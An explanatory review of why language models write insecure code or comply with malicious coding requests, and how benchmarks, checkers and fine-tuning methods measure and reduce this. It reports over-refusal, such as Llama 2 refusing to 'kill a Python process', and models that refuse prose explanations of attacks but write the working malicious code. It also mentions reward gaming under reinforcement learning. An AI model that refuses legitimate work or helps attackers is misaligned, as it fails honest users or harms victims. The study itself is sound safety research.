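# Reducing insecure and malicious code from language models through training, intent detection and output filters

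## Why models write insecure code and code for attackers

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Much of that training text is public source code, so these models can turn a plain English description into a working program, and developers now use them for much of their daily work. But a model may write an ordinary program with a security hole that an attacker later exploits, or it may write a program designed to do damage because a user asked for one.

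*Insecure code* is code that is written for a legitimate purpose but contains a flaw an attacker could exploit. A *malicious request* is a request for code or instructions meant to cause harm or gain unauthorised access.

### One bad line and one bad request

Suppose a developer asks for a Python function that reads a program's settings from a file in YAML, a plain-text format for configuration. The obvious choice is `yaml.load`, but a YAML file can contain instructions for building arbitrary Python objects, and `yaml.load` with a permissive loader follows them. Anyone who controls the file can therefore run their own code on the machine and, according to Semgrep's *avoid-pyyaml-load* rule, steal files or install malware. Bandit's *B506* recommends `yaml.safe_load` instead because it builds only simple objects such as integers and lists, which are all a settings file needs. A test that only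 checks whether the settings load will pass with either function. Since version 6.0, released in October 2021, the PyYAML library has made this mistake a little harder by requiring the caller to name a loader, so the insecure line now looks something like `yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.Loader)`.

Suppose a different user asks for a program that records every keystroke on someone else's computer and sends the passwords to a remote server. The model may return code with no flaws, but careful, well-tested code would do more harm here than broken code.

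The two failures call for opposite responses. The model should give the developer with the settings file better code, because the need is honest and refusing would help nobody, but it should refuse the password thief. A remedy for one failure can therefore do nothing for the other, or make it worse. A model that always picks `safe_load` is no less useful to thieves. A model that has become too cautious about passwords may turn away the developer who wants to store them properly, which is *over-refusal*, or refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious coding prompts and found that writers on "code security" routinely treat the two problems as one, and that many benchmarks under that name test only for flaws in code written for legitimate requests.

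Semgrep, Bandit, CodeQL and CodeGuru are *static analysers*, programs that look for flaws in code without running it. They label what they find with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue with funding from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Analysers can label the same flaw differently. Semgrep files the YAML flaw under CWE-502, unsafe deserialisation, and Bandit files it under CWE-20, poor validation of input. Analysers also miss some flaws and sometimes flag harmless code, a mistake called a *false positive*. Roelandt, in *False positive when yaml.load is used with "Loader=yaml.SafeLoader"*, reported that Bandit flagged `yaml.load` even when the programmer had chosen the safe loader. The maintainers have since fixed this.

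### Pattern-based fallback

Models can write insecure code even when a secure version would be just as short and easy to write. The usual explanation is that public code is full of insecure examples. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls this the "path of least resistance", meaning that the most likely continuation is code that works but contains a vulnerability. *Pattern-based fallback* is a model's habit of reproducing a common but insecure coding pattern instead of working out what security the task requires.

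Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, tried to measure how often models write insecure code. They gave 500 programming tasks to each of seven widely used models, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. There were 100 tasks each on memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and handling user input. The tasks read like ordinary work, such as writing a C function that reads *n* integers and returns them as an array. The researchers checked the resulting 3,500 programs with COBALT, a tool their own company builds.

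COBALT first searches the code for suspicious places, such as a memory allocation with no check on its size. It then writes the condition for failure as a formula and passes it to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a formula true. Any values Z3 finds are inputs that trigger the fault. For example, the line `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves room for *n* integers of four bytes each, appeared in the output of all seven models. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers wrap round to zero at 2^32. If *n* is 2^30 + 1, the product is 2^32 + 4, which wraps to 4. The program reserves four bytes and then writes more than a billion integers into them, which a single comparison before the allocation would prevent.

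By this measure, 55.8% of the programs were vulnerable, ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. Z3 produced a concrete triggering value in 1,055 cases, a little over half of the total; the rest depend on COBALT's patterns alone. The proofs hold only for the arithmetic the formula assumes, and on most current machines C computes that product in 64 bits, where the same *n* does not wrap. Blain and Noiseux ran attacks on seven representative findings, and six worked, including a database query that returned every record in a test database. So at least some of the flaws are real, but results from a company's own checker on tasks its founders chose are a poor basis for saying that half of all model-written code is vulnerable.

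The study gives better evidence that the errors are regular. The best and worst models differ by 14 points, while the categories differ by as much as 62, from 25% in cryptography to 87% in integer arithmetic. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, found the same pattern with a sounder method, running 12 models' programs against security tests on 899 tasks. The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, and the choice of model explained 6%. They also sampled each model several times per task. For 86% of the insecure working programs, every other working program from the same model on the same task was insecure too. This consistency is what one would expect from a habit, since careless slips would vary between attempts. Neither group traced a flaw back to particular training text, so the origin of the habit remains an inference.

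Stronger models seem to write less insecure code. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) reported the reverse in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*. Among seven models of the time, the better coders made more insecure suggestions, and the researchers speculated that a model good at learning patterns also learns the bad ones. The pattern they found no longer seems to hold for the most capable models. Rahman and colleagues found that 24–60% of working programs from open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) failed a security test, against 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though they tested those two on only 80 tasks. Blain and Noiseux did not include the most capable models.

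### Knowing and doing

Models still wrote mostly vulnerable code when the prompt mentioned security. Blain and Noiseux tested this on an earlier set of 50 tasks and five models by adding an instruction to follow best practice and guard against integer overflow. The vulnerable share fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of ten programs out of 250. Mistral Large improved by 12 points and Llama 3.3 got slightly worse. Results on memory allocation barely changed, even though the instruction included a warning about the flaw being tested there.

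Blain and Noiseux then took 89 programs from this set that Z3 had proved vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security. The models identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o caught 12 of its 18. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have the security knowledge but fail to apply it when writing code.

This is suggestive, but all 89 programs in the test were flawed, so a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 89. The score of 70 is therefore not enough to tell whether the reviewers recognized the flaws or would have flagged most code anyway. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to judge 400 flawed and 400 safe samples, and it flagged 365 of the flawed ones and 305 of the safe ones. At that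 rate, it would flag about 68 of 89 safe programs, almost as many as the 70 flawed ones flagged in *Broken by Default*. That was a different model on different code, so it does not show that those reviewers were guessing.

*SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate text before answering, can produce insecure code even when that text contains the fact needed to avoid the flaw. In one case, a model had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. Its reasoning text stated that the characters `#` and `?` would make a prefix invalid, but the check it drafted looked only for slashes and empty text. The reasoning then reviewed the draft and described it as sufficient, and the model delivered the code. A prefix like `evil.com#` passes this check and sends the request to the attacker's site.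 Across six reasoning models, between 5% and 61% of the working programs whose reasoning mentioned security still failed a security test, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Is asking for secure code as futile as the 4 points suggest? Apparently not in general. Xu and colleagues tried it in August 2026 on six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the share of safe programs rose from 21.8% to 84.3%. Their low starting point partly reflects the tasks, some of which tell the model outright to use a dangerous function such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits. A general reminder may well be enough to make a model swap out a notorious function, and not enough to make it add a check that nobody asked for. The models matter too: on the same kind of task, four smaller open-weight models reached only 33.9% with the reminder. (The scores come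 from a classifier that agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of generated programs, so small differences mean little.)

To narrow down what is missing, Xu and colleagues had a separate model read each task and predict which CWE weaknesses were likely to arise, then passed these predictions to the model writing the code. For the four open-weight models, this raised the share of safe code from 33.9% to 91.2%. Weaknesses drawn at random from the CWE catalogue gave only 44.2%, so most of the gain came from identifying the relevant ones. The names of the relevant weaknesses alone, with no description or advice, still gave 88.0%. Because the names don't explain how to avoid the weaknesses, the model writing the code must have supplied the remedy itself. When that model had to diagnose and repair its own draft instead, the share was only 54.9%.

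These models can often produce the fix but fail to identify when a task calls for it, so "the model knows but does not act" is probably too simple a description. A request to review code for vulnerabilities already indicates that there is something to look for. This does not show that training can close the gap. Blain and Noiseux suggest that training models to review code does not carry over to writing it, but they did not train any models, so their results cannot settle the question.

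### Where models beat human answers, and where they don't

Models learned their insecure coding habits from people, so their code should be compared with human code. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared 411 programs by nine open-weight models with 117 answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site programmers have long copied code from, on the same 31 security-sensitive tasks. Rashidi scored each from −1 to 1 by searching for secure and insecure patterns. The models averaged 0.40 and the human answers 0.12.

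The models did much better at storing passwords. All of their programs used a hash function designed for passwords, compared with 17% of the human answers. They also checked login tokens more thoroughly and did not build database queries by pasting in user input, as some human answers did. In these tasks, the secure practice is a well-known library call, and many popular human answers predate the advice to use it.

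The models did worse on other tasks. When the task was to run a shell command on a user's input, 42% of their programs used the dangerous direct form, compared with 14% of the human answers. They often fetched user-supplied web addresses without checking where they led. They also wrote secret keys straight into the code, which the human answers in the sample did not. This happened when the task was a login flow or a session cookie and the secret was an incidental detail. When the task was specifically to load a secret, the models' programs read it from the environment or a secret store. This looks like pattern-based fallback again, with the models following good practice when security is the subject of the task and reverting to the habitual form when it is not. Rashidi's repair test seems to fit this pattern, since the models were better at replacing an unsafe call than at adding a missing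 check. Given flawed Python code to fix, they replaced an unsafe database query in all seven attempts but stopped a user-supplied file name from escaping its folder in only two of seven.

The comparison is rough. A text search can detect that a program calls a strong hash function, but not whether it uses the function correctly. The sample of human-written answers is small (six on password hashing in Python, two on fetching an address) and consists mostly of fragments, which have fewer places where a secret could appear. Leading commercial models are absent. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that models merely reproduce the average of old public code, because their password storage is plainly better than that average.

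### Dual use

Malicious requests raise a difficulty that insecure code does not, because the same code can serve a legitimate user or an attacker. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a script that encrypts a person's home directory. Someone worried about a stolen laptop could want the same script as a ransomware gang, which encrypts a victim's files and sells back the key. Code or knowledge that is useful to both defenders and attackers is called *dual use*. Whether to write the script depends on what the user means to do with it, which nobody can determine from the code alone.

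Bhatt and colleagues therefore built their test around intent, and found in 2023 that seven models complied with 53% of requests to help with cyberattacks. But one of their own examples asks for a script that scans a network for services with serious vulnerabilities, which is routine work for a hired security tester. Intent is often as hard to judge from the request as from the code. A patient attacker can also split a harmful job into steps that each look innocent.

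Models also write code for attackers for a reason that has less to do with ambiguity. Young and Moody report that, in their own unpublished benchmark, thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests to explain something harmful but complied much more often when asked for the matching working code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across the models. Developers may have taught these models to refuse mainly with examples in prose, which would lead them to treat a request for code as an ordinary programming task. If so, these refusals depend more on the form of a request than on its danger.

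### Where a measure can act

A developer of models can intervene in training, on the request, or on the output.

Training changes the model itself and can address both failures. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer trains the model further on example answers to imitate, such as secure programs or polite refusals. *Preference optimisation* uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely than the other. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This method can penalise a flaw without anyone writing the correct program, but the model may find unintended ways to score well.

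An *intent classifier* screens requests without changing the model. It estimates from a request or conversation whether the user seeks harm, and the system can then refuse or pass the job to a less capable model. This doesn't help the developer with the YAML file, who had no harmful intent.

An *output filter* checks generated code before anyone uses it, and can warn, block the code or send it back for revision. It can run after the program is finished or while the model is still writing it, as in the system Han and colleagues built. A filter works well in the YAML case because the flaw is visible in the code, but poorly for the home-directory script, because the code is the same whether the files belong to the user or to a victim.

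## How security, working code and over-refusal are measured

Researchers test secure coding by giving a model ordinary programming tasks, then either searching its code for known bad patterns or running the code and attacking it. They test refusal by giving the model harmful or harmless requests and judging whether it helped. Errors in that judgment are sometimes large enough to make a decline look like an improvement.

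### Searching code for insecure patterns

CyberSecEval, a suite of tests from Meta, uses a static analyser that Bhatt and colleagues wrote for it. The analyser has 189 rules covering 50 CWE weaknesses in eight programming languages. They ran it over open-source code and turned the insecure lines it found into tasks. In the "autocomplete" tasks, the model receives the ten lines before the insecure one and continues the code. In the "instruct" tasks, it receives an English instruction that another language model wrote from the original code, such as to parse a CSV file in C. The analyser then checks the answer, and the model passes if no rule matches.

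CodeLMSec, also from 2023, uses prompts that a language model generated from a few examples, and checks the resulting code with CodeQL. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) point out that neither benchmark checks whether the code works, so a function with an empty body passes both.

Bhatt and colleagues saw this problem and added a separate quality score, which measures how closely the answer's text matches the original code. But the original code contains the flaw, so a model that reproduces it will tend to score higher. The scoring may therefore explain part of their finding that models that are better at coding make more insecure suggestions.

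### Running the code and attacking it

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests function and security together by running the code. It has 119 tasks in five languages, covering 31 CWE weaknesses. The model receives a partly written source file and a description of a function that involves a risky operation, with no mention of security. One set of tests checks that the function works, and another checks how it behaves when attacked. On the YAML task from the previous section, `yaml.load` with a permissive loader would pass the first set but fail a security test whose settings file contained a hidden command. Each task also includes two reference solutions, one that works but is insecure and one that passes both sets, which shows that the tests can distinguish secure code from insecure code.

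BaxBench does the same for whole back-end applications, the parts of websites that run on the server. It runs attacks on the applications that pass the functional tests, and Santos de Moura and colleagues report that the attacks succeed against about half of them.

A program fails these tests only if it misbehaves, so they avoid the false alarms that pattern matching produces. A program that passes has withstood only the attacks its testers wrote for the weakness they were testing for, and it may have other weaknesses.

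Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval on 32 models from seven families, with 100 attempts per task, and published the results in October 2026. They measured the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and are secure. In every family, the newest models pass both the functional and security tests more often than the oldest, but no family has closed the gap, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's remains wide. Most models still write code that lets an attacker forge log entries by inserting line breaks into logged text. The newest Google and OpenAI models also got worse on some memory and integer weaknesses that their predecessors had handled, which an average score would not show.

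The two styles of test can give very different results for the same model. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was secure on 61.5% of CyberSecEval's tasks and 33.6% of CWEval's. The tasks differ, so the checker can't account for the whole gap, but broken programs easily pass a pattern search and seldom pass a test that has to run them.

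### The Effective Safety Rate

Since broken code can look secure, a useful score has to count security and function on the same program. The *Effective Safety Rate*, as Wu and colleagues define it, gives each of *N* tasks a functionality score *f* between 0 and 1, and a security score *s* that is 1 if the code is secure and 0 if it is not. The rate is the average of their product:

Effective Safety Rate = (f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + f_N s_N) / N

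Suppose a model attempts four tasks:

| Task | Functionality *f* | Secure? | Contribution *f* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | yes | 0 |

Three of the four programs are secure, so the safety rate is 75%. Average functionality is 2.5/4, or 62.5%. The Effective Safety Rate is 1.5/4, or 37.5%, because one working program is insecure and one secure program does nothing.

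The two averages don't determine the Effective Safety Rate. If the insecure program had been the one that does nothing, the averages would still be 75% and 62.5%, but the Effective Safety Rate would be 62.5%. Testing security on one set of tasks and functionality on another therefore can't show how much usable, secure code a model writes. When Wu and colleagues trained CodeLlama-7B for security, its safety rate and functionality on CWEval both rose by a point or two, but its Effective Safety Rate fell from 19.0% to 18.1%.

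Metrics differ in whether they give partial credit. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses a strict count as its main result, counting only programs that pass every functional and security test. On the four tasks above, that gives 25%. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) considered the strict count too harsh on programs that a developer could finish in a few minutes. Their SAFE score multiplies security by (e^p − 1)/(e − 1), where *p* is the share of functional tests passed. A secure program that passes half its tests earns 0.38, instead of the 0.5 that proportional credit would give, and the score for the four tasks is 34.4%. Partial credit makes progress on hard tasks easier to see, but the strict count is a better guide to what someone could deploy.

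Wu and colleagues measured *f* differently on the two benchmarks. For CWEval, which has unit tests, they used the share of tests each program passed. CyberSecEval has no unit tests, so they had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade each program from 0 to 5. An Effective Safety Rate on CyberSecEval is therefore affected by errors in both a pattern search and Gemini's grading.

### What checkers miss and what they imagine

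Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 answers per language by hand to test their analyser. Of the answers it flagged, 96% were insecure, and it caught 79% of the insecure ones. The 79% is probably too high, because the tasks came from insecure lines that the analyser's own rules had picked out. The gap between an analyser and human reviewers was far larger in a study, cited by Santos de Moura and colleagues, of code from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people reading the code found it in 74%.

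Dai and colleagues compared five checkers on the same programs, which came from a small Mistral model trained to write secure code. They labelled 42 programs by hand and found that half were flawed. The last column below follows from their counts:

| Checker | Flawed programs caught (of 21) | Safe programs flagged (of 21) | Share passed as secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 95% |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 88% |
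| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 | 0% |

The right answer is 50%. Bearer, another static analyser, came closest, partly because its false alarms offset some of its misses. The two language models flagged nearly everything. Qwen warned that one program leaked secrets into its logs, though the program did no logging. Both language models date from 2024 and the sample is small, but newer models may also flag too much, as GPT-5.5 did in the test by Xu and colleagues described earlier.

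A checker that misses most flaws also leaves no room to measure improvement. On 1,140 Python tasks, CodeQL rated nearly 100% of programs secure for every model Dai and colleagues tried, with or without security training. A test is *saturated* when almost every model gets full marks, and it then can't separate a good method from a useless one. For one trained model, CodeQL rated 98.8% of the programs secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%.

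### Re-testing the methods on the same programs

Most researchers who proposed methods for making models write secure code had tested security on one set of tasks and whether the code worked on another. Dai and colleagues re-tested four such methods, measuring both on the same programs. SVEN and SafeCoder train a model on secure and insecure examples, CodeGuard+ steers the model's choices as it writes, and PromSec scans the code and revises the prompt until the scanner finds no vulnerabilities. Dai and colleagues counted a program as secure only if none of three scanners, CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer, found a vulnerability.

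Most of the methods made the models perform worse. With PromSec, GPT-3.5's code scored as more secure on all three analysers, but the share of programs that were secure and passed every functional test fell from 32.2% to 24.5%. CodeGuard+ helped two models, but Dai and colleagues gave it an advantage by specifying which weaknesses the scanners had found in the untreated model's code.

The researchers then read the programs that worked but were insecure before treatment, and were secure but broken after it. For the DeepSeek model they examined, these programs were usually secure because the risky code had been deleted, which explained 60% of cases with SafeCoder and 92% with PromSec. In one example, the task was to create files containing random numbers, and the model under CodeGuard+ returned only the import lines and the start of the function.

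*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on Python tasks whose unit tests cover both function and security. CodeQL rated 66.3% of SVEN's programs secure, 64.8% of SafeCoder's and 98.5% of PromSec's. Judged by the unit tests, only 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3%, respectively, were both secure and working. The researchers also rewrote the comments in the prompts to discourage security, for example by changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". PromSec's CodeQL score rose slightly, to 99.4%, but its share of secure and working programs fell to 3.1% because most of its programs no longer ran.

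These exact figures need some caution. Tessa and colleagues also report a stricter count, which requires the unit tests and all the other checkers to agree. For all three methods, this count is higher than the count from the unit tests alone, which should be impossible. They also left untreated models out of this comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the failure the methods caused. Dai and colleagues included untreated models, so their study is stronger evidence that the methods did damage. Both groups worked mainly with small or old models, so neither result rules out that training helps current ones.

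### Compliance with attack requests

CyberSecEval bases its malicious requests on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use. Security engineers wrote sentence fragments, which Bhatt and colleagues combined into prompts and had a language model elaborate. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten types of technique. The model under test answers each prompt three times. A pattern matcher first checks each answer for the wording of a refusal. If it finds none, one language model explains how the answer would bear on an attack, and another decides whether it would help. Bhatt and colleagues also read 465 answers themselves. They found that 94% of the answers the procedure had marked as helpful to an attacker did help, and that it had caught 84% of all the helpful answers.

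The score counts failed attempts to write malware as harmless, along with refusals, so a model that codes poorly looks safer than it would if it coded well. Some fragments describe the user as a "security tester" or request a "benign example". A model that complies on that basis scores worse for giving help that a real tester might reasonably expect.

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) measured refusals more directly, with 473 requests for malicious code. The eleven models tested refused 28.7% of them on average. They refused 40.4% of requests described in words, but only 11.5% when the prompt contained malicious code to complete or translate. They also refused 60.8% of requests that named the attack, compared with 28.4% of those that described what the program should do without using a word like "virus". These rates come from models of the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation and are weak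 evidence about models in use now.

Comparable rates for current models are hard to find, partly because researchers test on different collections of prompts.

### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

Many of those collections mix requests for working code with requests for knowledge, so a single refusal rate can't show how a model treats each. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) sorted 6,675 prompts from eight public collections. Five language models from five companies labelled each prompt as a request for working code or for knowledge. The majority label was malicious code for 4,748 prompts and harmful knowledge for 1,923, and four had no majority. The first group includes a request for a Python program that injects code into the Windows kernel, and the second includes a question about the steps in an effective jamming attack. Young and Moody left the testing of coding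 models to separate work, so the collection comes with no refusal rates.

At least four of the five judges agreed on 95% of the prompts, and all five agreed on 77%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. Young and Moody had already labelled 3,133 of the same prompts with another panel, which had only Qwen3-Coder-Next in common with this one, and the two panels gave the same label 94% of the time. So the labels don't seem to depend much on the choice of judges, though nobody has yet compared them with human labels.

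Mixing requests for code with requests for knowledge distorts refusal rates. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests for code and 90% of requests for knowledge. Young and Moody label all of RMCBench's prompts as requests for code, so the model would refuse 30% of them. They label the prompts they took from another collection, CySecBench, as 702 requests for code and 1,118 for knowledge, so the model would refuse 67% of those. A second model that refused 90% of the code requests and 52% of the knowledge requests would also refuse 67% of the CySecBench prompts, although it would be far less useful to someone who wanted working malware.

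The distinction between explaining attacks and writing malware also matters for defenders. Young and Moody argued in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) that security depends on people discussing attacks openly, so a model that refuses to explain them may hinder teaching and research. They contrasted such explanations with malware, which is ready to run. That seems right as a rule, though a detailed explanation may help a skilled attacker more than a crude script would.

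Counting refusals across the larger bank has its own problem, because it would reward over-refusal on about a fifth of the code prompts. These 971 prompts come from a collection called Scam2Prompt. They are innocent-looking developer requests that can lead a model to put a scam website's address into its code. The user has stated no bad intent, and the right response is clean code.

### Refusal of harmless requests

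Tests of over-refusal use requests that a model should answer, either alone or paired with harmful ones. CyberSecEval's False Refusal Rate (FRR) test has 750 harmless prompts that ask for code or scripts and resemble requests for an attack. *PurpCode* (2025) describes these prompts as wordy and introduces XSCode, a set of 589 shorter, harmless coding requests picked by hand from over 3,000 candidates.

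XSCode measures refusal and code security together. A model scores only if it answers and CodeGuru finds nothing wrong with the code, so a higher score could mean fewer refusals, safer code or code whose flaws CodeGuru is less able to detect. The FRR test is a clearer measure of how often a model refuses honest users.

XSTest covers more than coding. It pairs safe and unsafe questions that look alike, to catch models that react to single words. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Llama 2 refused, responding that it could not help harm "any living being, including a Python process". XSTest is now too easy for some models. Four that Al Hasan and Biswas tested refused none of its safe questions, and three of them gave harmful answers to 2% to 12% of the unsafe ones.

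Refusals are much easier to judge than harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade the same answers. Across the models tested, the two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36. One judge put Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly over answers that gave some help along with a warning, which are common when a request is dual use. The study used general prompts about sensitive topics, so the amount of disagreement may be different for code.

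In one study of 21 open-weight models, over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. One model refused 41% of harmless prompts on another test and still complied with 12% of the harmful ones. A buyer therefore can't use one rate to predict the other. But the study compares models that different companies trained in different ways, so it doesn't show whether training a given model to refuse more attacks also makes it refuse more legitimate requests.

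## Fine-tuning on secure and insecure examples

Secure and insecure versions of a program often differ by only one number or function name. A model that learns by imitating the secure version therefore spends most of its training on lines that both versions share. Researchers have tried to focus training on the differences, and in their own tests they mostly report large security gains with minor side effects. Rival groups that re-ran two of the methods found much larger side effects.

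### A penalty on insecure tokens

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which adds a penalty for insecure code to supervised fine-tuning. The penalty uses only the model being trained, without the second, insecure model that SVEN needed for comparison.

Each training example contains an instruction and two programs that do the same job, one secure and one insecure. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function that generates an RSA encryption key. The two programs are identical except that the secure one makes the key 2048 bits long, the recommended minimum, and the insecure one makes it 1024 bits long.

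SafeCoder compares the two programs token by token, where a token is a word or fragment of text that the model handles as one unit. It builds a mask *m* for each program, which is 1 for tokens that differ and 0 for tokens that don't. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

Likelihood loss on the secure program = −Σ *m*ₜ log P(token *t*)

Unlikelihood loss on the insecure program = −Σ *m*ₜ log(1 − P(token *t*))

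P is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading the instruction and the code so far. Suppose the model has written `bits=` and each key length is a single token. With natural logarithms, the losses might change like this:

| | P(2048) | P(1024) | Likelihood loss | Unlikelihood loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.61 | 1.20 | 2.81 |
| After training | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

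The penalty distinguishes insecure alternatives from safe ones, which the likelihood loss does not. If the model gave 2048 a probability of 0.5, the likelihood loss would be 0.69 whether the other half went to 1024 or to 4096, which is also a safe length. The unlikelihood loss adds another 0.69 if it went to 1024 and nothing if it went to 4096.

The mask matters because the insecure program is mostly good code. Without the mask, the penalty would also apply to the import line and `return key`, which the secure program needs too. When He and colleagues removed the masks, the share of secure programs from StarCoder-1B fell from 92.1% to 79.9%. Removing the penalty but keeping the mask on the secure program reduced the share to 87.0% for StarCoder-1B, and from 90.9% to 79.0% for Phi-2, another small model.

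Good pairs of insecure and fixed code are rare. Jingxuan He and colleagues started with 145 million changes to public projects on GitHub and used keywords to pick out about 150,000 that might be security fixes. They kept a change only if CodeQL found a weakness before it and none after it. After removing duplicates of common weaknesses and cleaning the data, they had 465 pairs. GPT-4 wrote the instruction for each pair, leaving out any mention of security. Adding SVEN's data brought the set to 1,268 pairs covering 25 CWE weaknesses.

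To preserve the model's other abilities, SafeCoder mixes these pairs with a much larger set of ordinary instructions and answers and trains on the latter in the usual way. With ordinary instruction training alone, 66.6% of the programs CodeLlama-7B wrote were secure, and adding SafeCoder raised this to 91.2%. The model's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, fell from 36.8% to 35.9%. The other five models showed similar security gains, and none lost more than three points on HumanEval.

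These results come from favourable conditions. He et al. used CodeQL both to select the new training pairs and to grade the test programs, and they checked each program only for the weakness its task was meant to provoke. They also measured security and function on different tasks, which can hide broken code.

The training also generalized poorly to weaknesses missing from the data. On test tasks built around such weaknesses, Mistral-7B improved from 57.7% to 67.4%, but two other models changed by only about a point and StarCoder-1B fell from 61.4% to 57.4%. This suggests that SafeCoder mostly replaces specific insecure patterns with specific secure ones. A developer would therefore need examples of every weakness that matters, but only a few hundred examples were found on GitHub.

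### Learning from repaired mistakes

Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *PROSEC* that public code changes contain few examples of insecure code because programmers avoid most of it before they save a change. Only about 0.7% of ordinary coding exercises led the models to write code with a detectable weakness. ProSec gets more examples by collecting mistakes from the model it will train.

ProSec therefore rewrites the exercises to make mistakes more likely. One exercise is to write a Java program that finds the first non-repeating character in a text. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, combines this exercise with a description of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run their code by submitting it as input. The new task is to write a web application that displays the character along with the original text. The application is vulnerable if it puts the text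 on the page without cleaning it. The rewritten tasks produced about 25 times as many vulnerable programs as the originals, at a cost of around $5 for each weakness.

ProSec has the target model attempt each task several times and uses a static analyser to find the vulnerable answers. It then shows the model each vulnerable answer, names the weakness and asks for a fix. If the analyser finds no vulnerabilities in the fixed version, the two programs form a training pair. Because the target model wrote both, training on them should change how it usually writes code less than training on examples from another source would.

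ProSec trains on these pairs with preference optimisation. Its default method, SimPO, uses this loss:

Loss = −log σ(β × *a* − β × *b* − γ)

Here *a* is the average log-probability per token of the fixed program, *b* is the same average for the vulnerable one, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the fixed program becomes more likely relative to the vulnerable one, and γ sets how far *a* should exceed *b*. Averaging per token keeps the longer program from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens.

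Training on the repaired pairs alone could teach the model to clean text everywhere, including in programs that only print it to a terminal. ProSec counters this by adding pairs for ordinary tasks. Given the original Java exercise, the model learns to prefer its normal answer over the fixed code from the web application.

Xu, Su and colleagues tested models trained with ProSec on 694 tasks from CyberSecEval. The vulnerable share of CodeLlama-7B's code fell from 52.0% to 26.0% after training on ProSec's pairs, and to 40.3% after the same kind of training on SafeCoder's pairs. ProSec also raised the model's average score on a multilingual version of HumanEval from 24.9% to 29.0%. Part of ProSec's advantage comes from having more data, but when they trained another model on a random subset of ProSec's pairs the same size as SafeCoder's set, 28.9% of its code was vulnerable, compared with 33.1%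 after training on SafeCoder's pairs.

However, ProSec selected its training pairs with the same analyser that CyberSecEval uses for grading, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding the patterns it flags. As with SafeCoder, nobody checked whether the programs that passed the security test also worked.

In one experiment, the team varied how many of the ordinary-task pairs it used in training. With 70% of them, 25.6% of the code was vulnerable and the model solved 45.1% of ordinary coding problems, slightly more than before training. With only 10% of them, the vulnerable share fell to 5.9%, but the model lost most of its ability to program, solving just 15.3% of the problems.

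### Concentrating on the changed lines

SimPO compares whole programs, even if they differ in only one line. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) argue that this weakens the signal from the few tokens that affect security. Their method, *localised preference optimisation*, combines SimPO's comparison with a mask like SafeCoder's, so that only the tokens that differ count towards the preference for the secure program. The model is also trained to imitate the secure program's other tokens, which is meant to keep the surrounding code intact.

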